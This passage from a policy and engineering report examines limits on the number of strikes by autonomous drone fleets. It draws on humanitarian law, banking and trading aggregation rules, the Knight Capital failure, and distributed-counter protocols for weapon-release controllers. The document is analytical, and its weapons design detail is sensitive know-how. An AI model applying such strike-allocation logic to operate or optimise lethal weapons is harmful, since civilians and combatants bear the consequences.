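The ICRC therefore holds that the user must assess every possible strike in advance. Suppose 200 vehicles in the area fit the drones' target profile. The commander must be satisfied that a strike on any of them would be lawful at any time while the drones are active, taking into account foreseeable changes, such as civilians driving past. A budget of 12 strikes doesn't shorten this task, because any of the 200 vehicles could be among the 12 struck. But if the assessment is wrong, the budget limits the damage to what 12 strikes can cause.

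The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on both points. One alternative is to treat everything a weapon does after activation as a single attack. Another is to date each attack from the moment the sensors pick a target. At the September session, the US delegate said that any use of these weapons is an attack, which leaves open whether a use that produces 40 strikes is one attack or 40. The United States also denied that existing law requires a specific determination of legality before each use, and said that making one is not always possible. In its view, people have to make certain judgements in good faith based on the information they have. Singapore added that the law doesn't require perfect prediction. Neither does the ICRC, which asks users to account only for what they can reasonably foresee. The main disagreement is over how closely a commander has to examine strikes that may never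 happen.

### Advantage from an "attack as a whole"

Humanitarian law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Whether the harm is excessive can depend on how many strikes the commander considers together.

Suppose 12 radars with overlapping coverage watch a border. Destroying one achieves almost nothing because the radars beside it cover the gap, but destroying all 12 opens the way for bombers. If each strike is judged alone, it could seem excessive even if it endangered only a few civilians, because that judgment leaves out its contribution to the large advantage gained by destroying all 12.

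Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that military advantage should be assessed for the attack "as a whole" and not only for isolated parts of it. The US military's law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC accepts this approach only if the attack as a whole is a finite event with defined boundaries and the strikes are related, for example because they all help to destroy one composite target. Its example, which is close to the one above, is of autonomous weapons that attack radars as part of a larger air assault on an air-defence system. Without such a link, the user has to weigh each strike separately.

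These limits matter because judging an attack as a whole can hide wasteful strikes if the whole is loosely defined. Suppose 12 strikes on trucks stop an enemy column and 28 more add very little. If all 40 are assessed together, the advantage of stopping the column may seem to justify all the civilian harm, even though many of the last 28 could be unlawful when assessed individually.

Weighing strikes separately also has a weakness. If 40 unrelated strikes are each expected to kill one civilian, and each passes the test, no one has to ask whether 40 deaths were too many for what the fleet achieved. Whether strikes are weighed separately or together, the proportionality rule compares harm with advantage and sets no maximum number of strikes.

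The ICRC therefore proposes limits on numbers as well, but it uses two units. In discussing proportionality, it calls for limits on "the number of strikes in a single operation", while its final recommendations ask states to limit the number of engagements that "the AWS" (autonomous weapon system) can undertake. Under the first version, a commander would allow 12 strikes in the whole operation. The second allows 40 if each drone is a separate system, so the ICRC's recommendation has the same gap as the UN draft. The first version also has a loophole, since a commander could divide one operation into four and allow 12 strikes in each. A treaty would need to define an operation, perhaps by its target, area and commander, so that related strikes are counted together, much as some financial rules add up the trades of people who act together.

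The ICRC considers that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because their members can interact in ways that a commander cannot reasonably anticipate. Humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so on this view these swarms could not lawfully carry out even one strike. The ICRC also warns that autonomous weapons used against people in swarms could keep striking soldiers who are already wounded or trying to surrender, and leave no survivors. An action limit would reduce the number of such strikes but would not make any of them lawful.

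### Small attacks and the right of self-defence

A separate body of law governs when a state may use force at all, and it also has a dispute about adding up small events. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A single shot can be an attack under humanitarian law, but the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks, and that a mere frontier incident is not.

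An aggressor could exploit that threshold by striking often and keeping each strike small. In response, some states and lawyers argue that a victim may add up a series of related incidents and treat them as one armed attack, a theory known as the accumulation of events. The court has considered the idea in three cases without basing a decision on it.

In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States argued that it was helping to defend Nicaragua's neighbours. The court had too little information about Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. *Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf that the United States destroyed in 1987 and 1988. The United States defended the first action by citing a missile strike on a tanker and a series of earlier incidents, including mines and gunfire at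 its helicopters. The court found that "even taken cumulatively" these did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States. In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), Uganda said it had sent troops into Congo to defend itself against rebel raids. The court held that even if the raids could be treated as cumulative, Congo was not responsible for them.

Supporters of the theory point out that the court would hardly have asked whether incidents added up if the law forbade adding them. Sceptics reply that the court conceded nothing by writing "even if" and "even taken cumulatively", because the claim failed anyway in each case. They also worry that a state could save up old grievances and then present a large retaliation as self-defence, long after the last incident ended and force stopped being necessary. The three judgments are compatible with the theory but don't establish it, and they don't specify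 how many incidents would be enough.

The United States avoids much of the problem by rejecting the threshold. It holds that any unlawful use of force can give rise to the right of self-defence, though the response must still be necessary and proportionate. Even the International Court of Justice, in *Oil Platforms*, did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough to trigger that right.

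Whichever view prevails, how the owner divides strikes among drones makes no legal difference here, because the question is what the victim suffered and who was responsible. Forty strikes in one minute would look like a single operation, and a court could consider them together without any theory of accumulation. One strike a week for 40 weeks is a harder case, and an hourly budget would not prevent it.

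## Rules against splitting in banking and securities trading

Financial regulators have decades of experience with people who stay under a limit by splitting a large action into small ones. A money launderer can spread cash over many banks, and a trader can spread holdings over many accounts. In automated trading, a firm can also split a large action by accident, when its servers send many orders that each look acceptable. US rules address these problems by adding the pieces together, and regulators have described in detail how one large firm's controls failed. These rules were not written for weapons, so they apply to drones only by analogy.

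### Cash deposits and structuring

A US bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. If the rule applied only to single transactions, a customer with $12,000 could avoid the report by depositing $3,000 at each of four branches. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) prevents this by treating all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. The bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they bring more than $10,000 in or out on one business day.

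A similar rule for the example fleet would add up the strikes of all 40 drones, just as a bank adds up deposits at all its branches. But the bank has to combine only the transactions it knows belong together, and a drone that has lost contact has no information about how often the others have struck. Under a rule with the same condition, 40 isolated drones could each strike once without breaking it. A rule for fleets would therefore have to hold the owner responsible for the total, regardless of what information each drone has.

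The cash rule also applies only to transactions at one bank on one business day, so a customer could avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday, or by using five banks on the same day. US law addresses this with a separate crime called structuring. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which Congress enacted in 1986, makes it illegal to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, or to help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. According to the FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, structuring can involve any amount of cash, any number of banks and any number of days, whether the person acts alone or with others. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, confirms that deposits on different days can be structuring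 even though the bank doesn't have to add them together.

The ban on structuring covers more cases, but a violation is harder to prove because it depends on purpose. The FFIEC warns examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank must first look at the customer's history and circumstances.

A planner that spreads strikes over 40 drones is usually not doing so to evade a limit, so an offence like structuring would better fit the people around the planner. It could apply to a commander who divides one operation into four to get four budgets of 12, or to an official who buys 40 more drones because the limit applies to each drone. The ban on helping with structuring could apply to an engineer who knowingly sets up the software for them. A military would still need a rule that adds up the strikes regardless of intent.

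According to the Senate Banking Committee (2025), the $10,000 threshold has not changed since the reporting law began. The committee described a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. Inflation has made the rule stricter, because it now covers transactions that are smaller in real terms. A limit of 12 strikes would instead become less strict if munitions became more powerful.

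### Commodity position limits

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, limits how many futures contracts a speculator may hold in certain commodities. A trader with ten accounts could hold ten times the limit if the CFTC counted each account separately. The commodity rules in the eCFR therefore require traders to combine the positions in every account whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, or of which they own at least 10%. If two or more people act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding", the rules treat them as one person.

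The rules exempt businesses that are really separate. Someone who owns 10% or more of another firm doesn't have to combine its positions with their own if neither side knows the other's trading decisions and each uses a trading system it developed separately. The two must also keep their trading information apart, for instance by working in separate locations, and must not share employees who control trading decisions. The owner loses the exemption if they control several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies.

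This test is more useful than anything in the UN draft for deciding when several drones count as one system. Forty drones under one commander would count as one system because one person controls them all. A military that claimed two of its fleets were independent would have to show that the fleets had separately developed planners and did not share strike data. Jamming would stop the fleets from sharing data but would not make them independent, because they would still have the same owner and perhaps the same software. The test would also work for drones that fly a synchronised plan without exchanging messages.

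The rule is weaker in practice than as written. According to the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026), the agency has issued a series of "no-action" positions on the aggregation requirements since they took effect, and traders don't submit the reports described in the rule. In a no-action letter, an agency's staff say that they will not recommend enforcement in certain circumstances. The National Law Review reports that a 2019 letter confined the rule on identical strategies to people who use several accounts to try to evade the limits. The written rule doesn't require proof of intent, so this condition makes it harder to enforce. In 2025 the staff extended the relief again at the request of three industry groups, according to *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements*.

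### Limits that stop an order before it leaves

Position limits cap what a trader holds. The Market Access Rule controls what a broker's computers may send to an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010, six months after that year's crash. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, both for each customer and for itself. Its systems must reject any order that would take the total over a threshold. Suppose a customer has used $9.5 million of a $10 million threshold. The broker must reject the customer's next order for $1 million, even if the order is reasonable by itself and arrives through a different server.

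The rule also requires checks on single orders, such as whether the price or size is plausible and whether the order looks like a duplicate. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of all its financial checks and can't hand them to the customer. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Of these rules, this one is closest to a fleet-level budget. An equivalent for the example fleet would block the thirteenth strike within an hour, before the weapon was released, whichever drone requested it. The planner that chooses the targets could not raise the limit or reset the count.

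### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The main public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. SMARS ran on eight servers. In late July 2012 Knight began to install new code on them, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting started the old function when they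 reached the eighth server.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the counter, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS.

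SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight's unexplained trades collected in an internal account, the "33 Account", which had a limit of $2 million. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion in all, more than 3,000 times that amount. But Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could stop orders. It relied on people to watch a screen that showed positions only after the trades had happened. The screen did not display the limits or give automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly find the source because the account held several kinds of trades.

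The checks on single orders didn't help either. Knight checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, and there was nothing wrong with the 212 orders. Another control rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that, like these, arrived before the opening for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would have let through any number of child orders at ordinary prices. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it.

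A working limit on the total would have stopped the trading very early. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit would have stopped SMARS in about a second. A broker of Knight's size would need a higher limit for its normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the error after about 40 seconds. Knight already had software that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they reached their profit-and-loss limits, but it had no similar control for the firm as a whole.

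Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, the staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which allowed Power Peg to start on those too. A limit outside SMARS would have contained the damage even though the staff misdiagnosed the fault.

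The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year, and an internal review had concluded that Knight complied with it. The review mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. A military could make the same mistake by testing each drone's cap but not the fleet's total. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

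Knight's orders looked acceptable one at a time but were ruinous together, as the actions of 40 drones that each obey their caps could be. The comparison is imperfect because Knight's error began on one server, and a cap on the number of orders from each server could have stopped it early. The case is still strong evidence that a limit on the total is of little use unless the software checks it before acting.

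Some brokers still make a version of Knight's mistake. In the *Market Access Rule* section of its 2026 oversight report, the industry regulator FINRA criticises firms that rely on several stand-alone controls without considering them together, for example when one customer sends excessive messages through different connections and trading venues.

### How far the rules carry over to weapons

A broker can enforce a limit on total orders because they pass through its own systems, over reliable links, to a known set of trading venues. Customers have identified accounts, so the broker knows which customer's total each order counts toward. An exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken trade, and Knight could sell the shares it didn't want. A jammed fleet has no common checkpoint, its members may be unable to confirm who sent a message, and nobody can undo a strike. The Market Access Rule is therefore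 a good model for a fleet with working communications, but it doesn't cover what a drone should do when it can't find out the total.

Mistaken refusals also do more harm in war. A broker that rejects a valid order loses some business, while a drone that withholds a valid strike may leave soldiers undefended. Commanders will sometimes need to raise a limit quickly, as brokers do. FINRA recommends that firms have a process for approving and recording temporary increases, and that they return the limit to its original value afterwards. These practices would work for commanders too. If a commander allowed eight extra strikes for one hour, the limit would automatically return to 12 when the hour ended.

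The idea of counting cooperating actors as one carries over better because it does not depend on communication between them. Within one military, nobody has to prove an agreement between planners, since the same authority controls them all. The idea is harder to apply to an alliance. Suppose two countries agree on a joint limit of 12 strikes for fleets that act together, and 12 each for fleets that act independently. Each country sends 20 drones, and the two planners divide the targets by watching each other's strikes. Their combined limit is 12 if this counts as acting together and 24 if it doesn't.

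An investigator would probably find no message in which the planners agreed to anything, and the pattern of strikes alone would not prove an agreement. The investigator could rerun the operation in simulation, much as researchers have done with pricing algorithms, and hide one country's strikes from the other's planner. If the planner then chose different targets, that would show it had been responding to its ally, but not that the two had an agreement.

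It would be easier to ask what information each side had. When one firm partly owns another, the CFTC holds the owner responsible for knowing about the other firm's activities if the owner can in effect control that firm or routinely has access to relevant information about it. Under a similar rule, allies that routinely shared live strike data would count as one fleet without proof of an agreement. But each country could then get a separate budget of 12 by refusing to share its data, and without shared data their drones would be more likely to hit the same target twice or hit each other's troops.

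## Ways to hold a shared budget

A fleet does not need a broker's central checkpoint if each drone carries permission for its own strikes and the permissions together never exceed the budget. Engineers have used this idea since the 1980s to protect warehouse stock, account balances and network capacity. Their papers report tests on databases and internet traffic, not weapons, so the drone examples and their arithmetic are only illustrations.

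### The safety condition

A strike right permits one engagement. The issuer deducts it from the shared budget and assigns it to a particular platform. The right is outstanding until the platform uses it or can no longer use it. A fleet stays within a budget of B if, at every moment:

strikes made + strike rights outstanding ≤ B

Counting only the strikes already made is not enough to keep a fleet within its limit. Suppose the example fleet is allowed 12 strikes for a whole operation and has made 11. If two drones receive the total of 11 and both attack, the fleet makes 13 strikes. The safety condition allows only one drone to hold the right to make the twelfth strike.

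The sum of outstanding rights and strikes made rises only when the software issues a right. A strike turns an outstanding right into a strike made, and a transfer moves a right from one drone to another, so neither changes the sum. A right that lapses unused lowers it. The software therefore has to check the sum only when it issues a right, which it can do before launch. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures that let separate copies of a database change without coordination, gives the same condition for a shared counter: the decreases allowed across all copies must not add up to more than the counter's value.

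The condition limits strikes only if no drone can strike without a right. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) studied AI agents that spend a common budget and assumed that every protected action must pass through a gateway the agents cannot bypass. On a drone, the gateway would be the weapon-release component, kept separate from the planner.

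### A central counter

The simplest design keeps the whole budget in one central counter, for example at a ground station. The counter stores the number of rights left and a record of past requests. Before attacking, a drone sends the counter a request with a unique number. If any rights are left, the counter deducts one, saves the new total and then replies. If the reply gets lost, the drone resends the request with the same number, and the counter repeats its earlier answer without deducting another right.

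The counter has to check the total and deduct from it in a single step. In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) tested programs that read a counter starting at 6,000, checked that it was above zero and then subtracted one. Because other programs could subtract between the check and the deduction, they made more than 6,000 subtractions in total, and the excess grew with the number of programs. A stricter counter in a single data centre never exceeded the limit, but simultaneous updates collided, so half of the updates failed with 100 programs and 90% with 200. Those programs paused for only a tenth of a second between operations, whereas requests from forty drones that each ask a few times an hour would rarely collide.

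The attack itself causes a longer delay, because a drone may need ten minutes to reach and confirm its target, and may then call off the strike. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) deals with a similar problem in warehouses, where a clerk needs to hold stock while a customer decides whether to buy. The database sets the quantity aside, leaves the rest available to other clerks and returns whatever the customer doesn't take.

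Suppose eight drones are on attack runs and the counter has set aside one of the 12 rights for each. Between 4 and 12 rights will be left, depending on how many drones strike. O'Neil's method tests each new request against the lowest possible value, so the counter can grant at most four more rights. If five drones strike and three call off their attacks, seven rights are left. A database that locked the whole counter during each run would let only one drone attack at a time.

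A central counter is easy to inspect, and any drone in contact with it can use any remaining right. But if the enemy destroys the ground station or cuts its links, drones without a right can't get one, even if all 12 are unused.

### Fixed shares

The commander can avoid that dependence by dividing the budget before launch, for instance by giving 12 of the 40 drones one right each. Each drone stores its own number of rights, subtracts one before each strike and stops at zero, without sending any messages.

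The drawback is stranded rights, meaning rights on platforms that are lost, cut off or out of reach of any target. If each drone has a 30% chance of getting through, only 3.6 of the 12 rights arrive on average, and the fleet would use all 12 in about one raid in 1.9 million. Giving two rights each to six drones would not change the average.

Companies face the same choice with network traffic. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a service with ten data centres and a limit of 100 megabits per second. If each centre applies the full limit, total traffic can reach 1,000 megabits per second. If each gets a tenth of the limit, the service can use the full 100 only when demand is spread evenly across the centres.

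### Transferable rights

Letting drones pass rights to one another leaves fewer rights stranded, but the order of the steps in a transfer matters. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives the example of two air bases that have 80 planes each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base sets its own minimum at 50, it can send away 30 planes without consulting the other. To send 35, a base must first ask the other to raise its minimum to 55, and it may lower its own to 45 only after the other confirms.

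When one group transfers strikes to another, it has to lower its own limit before the receiving group raises its limit. Suppose two groups of drones may make six strikes each, for a total of 12, and the northern group gives two to the southern group. The northern group cuts its limit to four and then messages the southern group, which raises its limit to eight. If the message gets lost, the limits add up to ten, which wastes two strikes but is safe. If the southern group raised its limit first and the northern group never received the instruction to cut, the limits would add up to 14, two more than allowed.

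The message in this protocol contains only the change, "add two", so the southern group would go up to ten if a relay delivered it twice and the software did not recognise the duplicate. Balegas and colleagues avoid this with a structure they call a bounded counter, in which members exchange running totals instead of changes. Their published version keeps a number from falling below a minimum, and they note that the same method can enforce a maximum. Adapted to strikes, it looks like this:

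```
Each drone stores:
  R[i][i] = rights issued to drone i
  R[i][j] = all rights drone i has ever sent to drone j
  U[i]    = all rights drone i has ever used

rights(i) = R[i][i] + (sum of R[j][i]) - (sum of R[i][j]) - U[i]
            (both sums run over every j except i)

STRIKE by drone i:
  if rights(i) < 1, refuse
  U[i] = U[i] + 1
  save, then release the weapon

TRANSFER of n rights from drone i to drone k:
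  if rights(i) < n, refuse
  R[i][k] = R[i][k] + n
  save, then send R and U to drone k

MERGE when a drone receives another drone's R and U:
  for each entry, keep the larger of the two numbers
```

In the example fleet, drones 1 to 12 start with one right each. Drone 3 finds no target, while drone 27 has a target in view but no right. Drone 3 sets R[3][27] to 1, which reduces its own rights to 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, and sends its record. After merging the record, drone 27 has 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 right. It sets U[27] to 1 and strikes. The enemy then shoots down drone 8, which has not used its right.

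| Event | Strikes made | Rights on working drones | Rights in transit | Stranded rights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Drone 3 sends its right | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Drone 27 receives it | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Drone 27 strikes | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| The enemy shoots down drone 8 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The method is safe because only drone 3 can change the entries for rights that drone 3 has used or given away, so its own copy of those entries is always up to date. It may not yet have received the records of rights that other drones have sent it, but this can only make it undercount the rights it has left. Entries only grow, so old or repeated messages do no harm. If the transfer message is lost, drone 3 still has the transfer on record, and drone 27 can receive the right later from any drone that passes on the record.

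The fleet also needs a rule for when to transfer rights. In Balegas and colleagues' system, a member that is running low requests half the difference between its own rights and those of a member that has more, and no member gives away more than half of what it has. This works with thousands of rights, but a single right can't be split, so the rule would never move a right between drones allotted one each. A drone with a right and no target would have to send its whole right to a drone that requests it.

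For the same reason, the speed that Balegas and colleagues measured won't carry over to small budgets. Their counter handled most operations locally, with a few long delays when a member ran out of rights, and these delays became more frequent as the last of the 6,000 rights were used up. With 12 rights among 40 drones, 28 start with none and must wait for a transfer before they can strike.

### Leases and lost drones

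The table treats drone 8 as destroyed with its right unused, but the rest of the fleet may have detected only that it stopped sending messages. Balegas and colleagues point out that when a data centre fails permanently, the others can recover its rights from their own records. A drone's record may be out of date. Drone 8 may have struck just before it was lost, or it may still be flying with a broken radio. If the ground station gives its right to drone 30 and both drones strike, the fleet can make 13 strikes.

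A lease is a right that lapses at a set time if unused. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) developed the idea for computers that keep temporary copies of files from a server. A computer might hold a ten-second lease on a file, during which the server won't change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer stops responding, the server waits for the lease to run out before making the change.

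With a strike lease, the ground station gives drone 8 a right to fire that expires at 14:20, and the drone's release controller blocks firing after that. The ground station must not reissue the right until the lease is certain to have expired on drone 8's clock. Suppose every clock in the fleet is within two seconds of the true time. If drone 8's clock is two seconds slow, the drone can still fire until 14:20:02 true time. If the ground station's clock is two seconds fast, it shows 14:20:04 at that moment. The ground station therefore has to wait until its own clock shows 14:20:04.

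Without a known bound on the clock error, no waiting time is long enough, because a drone whose clock has stopped at 14:15 would treat its lease as valid indefinitely. Ordinary drift matters little over one operation, since a quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by about 0.07 seconds after an hour. Faults such as a restart that sets the clock back are more dangerous, so a drone should give up its leased rights whenever it can't confirm the time.

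Waiting for the lease to lapse rules out a future strike but not one that has already happened. Leases for reading files don't have this problem, because a computer that has only read a file leaves nothing behind that the server needs to count. Drone 8, however, may have used its right at 14:10 without being able to report it. If the budget is a total for the whole operation, the ground station can't reissue the right without evidence that the drone didn't strike, such as another drone's footage of the wreck with its munitions still on board.

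An hourly limit is easier to handle. Even if drone 8 struck at the last possible moment, that strike no longer counts against the limit an hour later, so the ground station can reissue the right shortly after 15:20, whether or not drone 8 used it. Without a lease, the station could never reissue the right, because a drone that is out of contact could strike at any time.

Short leases return stranded rights sooner, but a drone that needs eight minutes to reach its target can't use a five-minute lease unless it can renew it on the way. Message delay and the allowance for clock error shorten the usable period further. In Gray and Cheriton's model of a file server, ten-second leases removed 90% of the messages needed to keep copies current, and longer leases saved little more. The ten-second figure doesn't carry over to drones, because the savings came from computers reading the same file repeatedly.

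The ground station can also fail and restart. Gray and Cheriton's server stores the length of the longest lease it has granted and, after a restart, waits that long before allowing changes. Under an hourly limit, a ground station that had lost its records would have to wait an hour longer, because strikes made under the old leases could still count toward the limit. Under a limit for the whole operation, it would have to treat every right it might have issued as used.

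### Refunds and double spending

Double spending means using one right for two strikes. It can happen even if the budget was divided correctly at the start. Zhu and Wang describe two AI agents that are each allowed one payment. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling program eventually assumes the payment failed and refunds the right. The second agent spends the refunded right, and then the first agent's delayed payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

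Zhu and Wang's protocol counts an uncertain action against the budget until there is proof of what happened. Refunding it after a longer wait wouldn't solve the problem, because a missing reply doesn't show whether the action failed or only the reply did. The protocol places every right in exactly one of six states, and the counts must always add up to the number issued. For example, 12 rights could consist of 5 available, 1 in transit between drones, 1 reserved for an attack that has not begun, 1 with an unknown outcome, 3 used and 1 written off.

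A drone that aborts a strike can safely return its right to the budget only if it can no longer use that right. When drone 14 calls off an attack, its release controller should permanently cancel the permission, save a record of the cancellation, and only then return the right. If the controller returned the right first and restarted before saving the cancellation, the old permission might still work.

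For the same reason, the bounded counter records the strike before it releases the weapon. If the drone loses power between the two steps, it wastes a right. If the steps were reversed, a drone could fire, restart from old memory, and fire again on the same right. Copying one drone's memory to a replacement is also dangerous, because both would then hold the same rights.

Zhu and Wang proved that their protocol stays within the budget under stated assumptions, checked a limited model of it by computer, and ran experiments in which programs crashed at awkward moments. The protocol never exceeded the budget. This is good evidence that it tracks the budget correctly, but it relies on a gateway that can prove whether an action happened. A drone may be unable to prove whether its munition left the rail before the power failed.

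The system never restores a right it has written off, even if proof arrives later that no strike took place. The commander can still authorise an extra strike, but would be accepting that the total may reach 13.

### Budgets for groups

A large force can divide its budget in layers. The commander of the example fleet could give four rights to each of three groups, and each group's leader could divide them among its drones. The safety condition then applies at every level. A group's strikes plus its outstanding rights must not exceed four, and the groups' budgets must not add up to more than 12. Ten fleets could share an overall limit in the same way.

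Each group's leader stores the group's budget and a record of the rights the leader has given out. Most messages stay within the group, and leaders contact the commander only to move rights between groups. One group may therefore run out while another has rights to spare. If the enemy destroys a leader that has not yet shared out its four rights, they can no longer be used.

Mistakes are most likely when groups merge. Suppose two groups have four rights each, and the first sends two to the second. If the groups then merge and someone adds the first group's old count of four to the second group's current count of six, the merged group appears to have ten rights, although only eight exist. Zhu and Wang's protocol tracks individual rights instead of totals. If the first group's list contains rights 1 to 4 and the second group's contains 3 to 8, the overlap shows that one list is out of date,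 and the protocol rejects the merger.

A group that finishes early can return its unused rights to the commander, but not a right whose outcome is unknown.

### Hourly limits and token buckets

An hourly limit has to restore used rights, unlike a limit on the total for an operation. With a bounded counter, a drone that strikes at 14:10 can add one new right to its own entry, R[i][i], at 15:10. The number of strikes in the past hour plus the number of unused rights then never exceeds 12. A drone that destroys itself on impact can't do this, so a ground station would have to issue the new right.

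Computer networks often use a token bucket instead. The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. Each action removes one token, and an empty bucket blocks further actions. At the start of any period of length t, the bucket contains at most b tokens, and it gains at most rt during the period. A fleet that uses a token bucket for strikes can therefore make at most b + rt strikes in any such period.

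To keep the example fleet within 12 strikes in any hour, the bucket's capacity, b, plus its hourly gain must not exceed 12. A bucket of 12 that gains 12 tokens an hour would allow up to 24 strikes in an hour, because the drones could use the 12 stored tokens at once and another 12 as they arrived. A bucket of four that gains eight an hour stays within the limit. It also prevents the fleet from making more than four strikes at once, whereas a rolling count would allow all 12 in the same minute.

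If each drone has its own bucket, the fleet can make as many as (sum of all b) + (sum of all r) × t strikes in a period of length t. The separate buckets guarantee the fleet's limit for every period only if their sizes add up to no more than the fleet's b and their rates to no more than its r. Both conditions are necessary because the sizes determine the total over very short periods, when almost nothing flows in, and the rates determine it over very long ones. If all 40 drones had a full copy of the bucket of four, they could make 160 strikes at once.

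Equal shares don't work here either. If 40 drones split a four-token bucket equally, each drone's bucket holds only a tenth of a token, which is never enough for a strike. At most four drones can have a bucket that holds a whole token, with each gaining two tokens an hour. To strike, any of the other 36 would need a transfer from one of these four, and the giver would have to reduce its own bucket and refill rate first.

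### Throttling by estimated totals

The last approach gives no member an individual right to part of the budget. In Raghavan and colleagues' design, each data centre measures its own traffic and regularly sends the figure to a few others chosen at random, which pass it on. Each centre uses these reports to estimate total demand. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the centre rejects each data packet with probability (demand − limit) ÷ demand.

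Suppose the drones would make 36 strikes in an hour without a limit, and the limit is 12. Each drone would refuse each strike with probability (36 − 12) ÷ 36, or two-thirds, so the fleet would make 12 strikes on average. But because the decisions are random, the fleet would exceed 12 in about 42% of such hours, even if every drone had a perfect estimate.

Estimates also lag during a sudden burst of strikes, when they matter most. If every drone sees an enemy column after a quiet hour, each drone's estimate is still below the limit, and all 40 could strike before the first reports arrive. Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that no distributed limiter can be both perfectly accurate and immediately responsive, because reports take time to travel.

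This is a reasonable compromise for internet traffic, since a short excess does little harm and computers can resend rejected packets. Another of their designs, which adjusts each site's share to its demand, kept traffic close to a 50-megabit limit with as many as 490 limiters. Stanojević and Shorten, in *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, criticised the existing methods as heuristic and unpredictable, and proposed two that they could analyse mathematically. But predictable average behaviour would not be enough for weapons if the thirteenth strike must never happen.

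Estimates could still help a fleet decide where to send its rights. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina separate the rules for dividing spare capacity from the protocol that keeps the total within the limit, which works however good or bad the division is. A fleet could use estimated demand to move rights towards the drones with the most targets, while each drone's release controller still required a right for every strike. If an estimate was bad, the fleet might send a right to the wrong drone and miss a target, but it could not make a thirteenth strike.

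## How much communication a shared count needs

Drones can exchange messages to detect when the fleet's total strikes have reached the budget, or to stop the total from exceeding it. Detection takes very few messages, but each report comes after the strike it describes, and other drones may fire before anyone reacts. To prevent a thirteenth strike when the budget is twelve, every drone must hold a right to strike before it fires. If the fleet assigns these rights during the mission, some drones have to wait for a reply before firing.

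### Overshoot during the reporting delay

Suppose each drone in the example fleet reports every strike to a ground station, which broadcasts an order to stop once it has counted 12. The 40 drones strike one after another over a minute, or one every 1.5 seconds. If a report takes three seconds to reach the station and the order takes three seconds to reach the drones, four more drones strike during those six seconds and the total reaches 16. The overshoot is the number of strikes that begin during the delay, roughly the strike rate multiplied by the delay.

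Radio is only part of the delay. If the drones report when a munition hits instead of when they release it, and each munition flies for 15 seconds, the delay grows from 6 seconds to 21 and the overshoot from 4 strikes to 14.

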